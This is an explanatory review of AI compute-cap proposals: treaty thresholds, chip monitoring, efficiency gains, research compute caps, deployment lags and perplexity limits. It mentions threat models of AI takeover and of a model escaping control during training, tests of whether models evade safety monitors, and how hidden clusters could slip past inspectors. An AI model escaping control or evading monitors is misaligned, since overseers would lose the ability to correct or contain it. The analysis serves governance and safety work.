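| *A Narrow Path* | Licence from 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban from 10^19 |
| Aguirre | Licence from 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban from 10^20 |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 10^24 | Monitored sites only, above 16 H100 chips |

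The company with the 3.8 × 10^25 run could go ahead under the rules in the first four rows. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would make it apply for a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the run. Scher and colleagues would also forbid it, because it is 38 times their limit.

### Why ban models smaller than existing ones?

The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They don't consider these models dangerous in the sense relevant to the treaty. People could keep using every model that existed when the agreement began, and developers could continue to post-train older models with up to 10^23 FLOP, so the world would keep roughly the AI it had when the treaty was signed.

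MIRI's main reason for the low number is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

The limit also allows for delay. MIRI assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On those figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing. The training compute of both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B falls within this range, so the limit would allow models roughly as capable as those two by the time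 it applied, even though it looks like a step backwards. MIRI suspects that progress is faster than the estimate, in which case the limit would allow more capable models.

Better methods would keep weakening the cap after that, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more capable AI. Approved runs could use only algorithms from before the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that the plan is still a gamble, because 10^24 FLOP might already be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

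### How would anyone verify a cap?

Scher and colleagues propose controlling the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing ones through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onward. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to these facilities and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this monitoring.

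Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden facilities. They expect the first two to remain workable under low limits, since inspectors can monitor each known chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Finding hidden facilities is the hardest part because smaller sites are less conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

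These sizes matter more for some caps than for others. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The table applies that speed to larger clusters.

| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years | Very poor |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Poor |
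| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | Very good, though not certain |

A cheat would need over 30,000 chips in one place, or a way to link several smaller sites, to break Aguirre's cap within a year. Breaking the cap of Scher and colleagues would take 1,000 chips and less than two weeks. The lower cap is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but they would have to find facilities that look like ordinary buildings. Even 16 chips could reach the 10^22 level, where monitoring is supposed to start, in about a week. MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and that it gave the ease of monitoring little weight.

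A complete record of chips would help, because an illegal cluster can't be larger than the number of missing chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for about 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips. The registry in the G7 commentary would have narrowed the gap if governments had started it in 2024, although it relied on owners to report their chips.

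### Should compute select models or forbid them?

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to select models for scrutiny, because it is too loosely related to capability and risk to show whether a particular model is dangerous. For example, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would block a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and allow a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but people can learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then "it might be too late". The study by Erben, Heim and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre gives this argument some support. They note that regulators may learn little about a model's risks from a notification before training, because there is no model to examine yet.

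This argument shows that testing can come too late, but not where to set a cap. If nobody can predict a model's abilities, nobody knows whether a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times too strict or already too lax. The case for a low cap also depends on judging that permitting an uncontrollable model is worse than forbidding a safe one, because a society can lift a ban later but may be unable to regain control of a model. People who think an uncontrollable model is unlikely will see the years of lost medical and scientific benefits as the greater harm, and will prefer to use compute as a filter, as Heim and Koessler do.

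Like the cap advocates, Behrens and colleagues distrust tests, but they mostly place their bans later. For models other than long-term planning agents, the Seoul briefing treats publishing the weights as the step that governments must prevent, because nobody can reverse it. For Scher and colleagues, that step is the training run, because a sufficiently capable model might escape control while its weights are still on the developer's servers.

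## Would a cap on training compute slow the frontier today?

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would probably have blocked several of the strongest AI models of 2026, but its effect would fade as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Some researchers therefore want to limit other things, such as the compute that companies spend on research, or the use of new models to develop their successors.

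### How quickly would a fixed cap lose its force?

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows any model that would once have taken:

C × g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set. To keep the limit on capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over those two years. Behrens's rule for lowering the threshold is based on this reasoning.

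A common estimate is threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate is meant to include post-training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^25 cap allows after two years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
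|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^27 | 10^23 |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^21 |

At the tenfold rate, the cap would have to fall below GPT-3's training compute within two years. Scher and colleagues would leave up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, enough to complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

A fixed cap would still slow progress, because developers could not combine better methods with bigger runs. If the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined gain would be twelvefold a year without the cap and threefold with it. On a logarithmic scale, progress under the cap would be 44 per cent as fast as without it. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would be 62 per cent as fast.

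These rates are uncertain. Researchers typically estimate them by comparing the training compute of models of similar ability from different years, but companies often keep that figure secret. Companies also differ in the quality of their methods and data, and Epoch AI cites a criticism that ignoring this could make one of its estimates up to nine times too high.

A cap might also stop some of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency, because some of it seems to depend on training runs getting larger. An earlier estimate put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed others, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. They attribute much of the rest to methods that help more as training runs grow, mainly the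 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small in the figures that AI companies use, because the companies probably measure progress every few months. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. A cap would have little effect on progress from better data.

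### Could researchers still find better methods?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough cap might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of MIRI estimated how strict it would have to be. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors, then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations required almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model.

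Barnett then checked which innovations would have been possible under different limits. Limiting total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, less than 1 per cent of GPT-3's, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100 chips. Both limits are far stricter than any proposed cap on training runs. Even the 10^24 cap of Scher and colleagues is 25,000 times the compute used for the Transformer paper. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures.

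Published papers usually leave out failed experiments and may omit the larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale, so the innovations took more compute than the papers report. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, their median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then start to hold research back.

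*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. It models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. This is compatible with Barnett's result, because each idea may take little compute to test, but a company with fewer chips can still test fewer ideas. However, the model describes a slowdown in all compute for training and experiments. A cap on individual training runs leaves a company with the same number of chips, and might free some of them for experiments.

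### What a training total leaves out

If only pretraining methods changed, governments could correct for that by lowering the cap regularly. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter argue that other changes in how developers train and use models are harder to correct for.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI probably made its reasoning model o1 by training GPT-4o this way, using perhaps less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on the GPQA Diamond science test rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A developer at the cap could therefore improve a model by moving some of its compute from pretraining to reinforcement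 learning.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Rules that count only the compute used to train the smaller model leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A cap would limit distillation over time, since nobody could lawfully train teachers above the cap, but developers could still distil any large models that existed before it.

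Developers can also give a finished model tools such as web search, or let it work on a problem for longer. Neither adds to its training compute, and both are becoming cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still describes them as one of the best options for identifying potentially high-risk models, and Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. Both views support using compute as a filter more than they support capping it.

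### Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote on X that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

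Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions that used more compute, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If those guesses are right, the 10^27 caps proposed by Aguirre and in *A Narrow Path* would have allowed every Claude model so far and would first block the larger one.

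A 10^25 cap would have had more effect. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers' models, and McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation. This implies that some Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. If methods improve tenfold a year, a 10^25 cap would delay a model that needs 10^26 FLOP by about a year. If they improve threefold a year, the delay would be just over two years.

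McCandlish's news is a bigger problem for treaties that rely on finding large clusters, because if a frontier model takes less compute than governments thought, a hidden project needs fewer chips to build one. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

### Would progress jump when the cap ended?

Critics of a pause worry about an overhang, in which companies keep accumulating chips under the cap and then use them all for a much larger run once it ends. In the example above, the largest run developers can afford grows fourfold a year, so they could suddenly increase their training compute sixteenfold after a two-year cap. Better methods would add less to the jump than critics sometimes suggest, because developers would already be using most of them in runs below the cap, except those that only help in larger runs.

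AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a compute restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up with where it would have been. Governments can avoid a sudden end by raising the cap in steps. Progress might not catch up fully, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large runs, and they would have less experience with large models. Even if it did, AI would only reach roughly the level it would have reached without the restriction, but society would have less time to adjust to each new model.

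An early pause could also waste the chance to slow down later, when it matters more. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody can tell in advance when the critical period will come.

### Limiting research compute and the use of new models

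In the second half of 2026, much of the debate shifted from pausing AI to "pacing" it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models and algorithms to copy.

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would count experiments, data generation, training runs and the AI agents that help with them toward this share. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In one example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 per cent to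 serve customers. Under the cap, it would move compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They have little confidence in any particular detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use it to set up stronger, more lasting controls.

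A separate estimate makes the figure plausible. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* calculates that a company with a tenth of the research and training compute would improve its AI about six times more slowly. By the same relationship, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute, from 66 to 15 per cent of the total, would make progress about three times slower. That would add a year to an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take six months. However, a company that increased its total compute 4.4-fold would regain its original research compute, so the share would have to fall as companies grew to preserve the slowdown.

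Barnett's results are less of a problem for this cap than for one on training runs. This cap wouldn't prevent any particular experiment that uses little compute, but companies would have to run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at once. Classifying the work is harder, because some safety research also improves capabilities.

Another option is to restrict the use of new models in AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two ways to do this. A lag allows a company to use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for this work, while a freeze bars it from using any model above a chosen capability level. Both slow the cycle in which each new model helps to build the next. They rate research compute caps as similarly good or slightly better, and favour combining a cap with a lag because the cap slows progress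 immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even lags require audited records of compute, because a company could otherwise use the newest model on unmonitored chips.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the scaling laws.

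Such a limit doesn't weaken as pretraining methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, developers reach the limit with half the compute. That matters now because OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, as Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop at the limit, whereas tests of the finished model come later.

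Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan's evidence was OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

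| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the data and on how each model splits text into tokens.

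Kaplan would instead combine a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This would catch models like o3, but developers would learn the capability score only after training the model, a delay that MIRI wants to avoid. A limit on loss would give earlier warning and could still be useful alongside Kaplan's measures.

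### How long could governments wait?

If governments wait to impose a compute cap until they are sure they need it, they may no longer be able to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips might spread too widely to track, or training methods might improve until small, unmonitored clusters were enough to build a dangerous model. If a single consumer chip were enough, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

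Training a dangerous model would also make later control much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites. Deleting the model might not reassure other countries, because they couldn't verify that no copies remained. And if the model could do AI research, restricting human researchers would no longer prevent better methods from making the cap less effective.

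Barnett thinks algorithmic progress and the development of dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. The paper therefore recommends acting before anyone can identify the point of no return. It proposes policies that would keep a cap possible while imposing a relatively small burden today.
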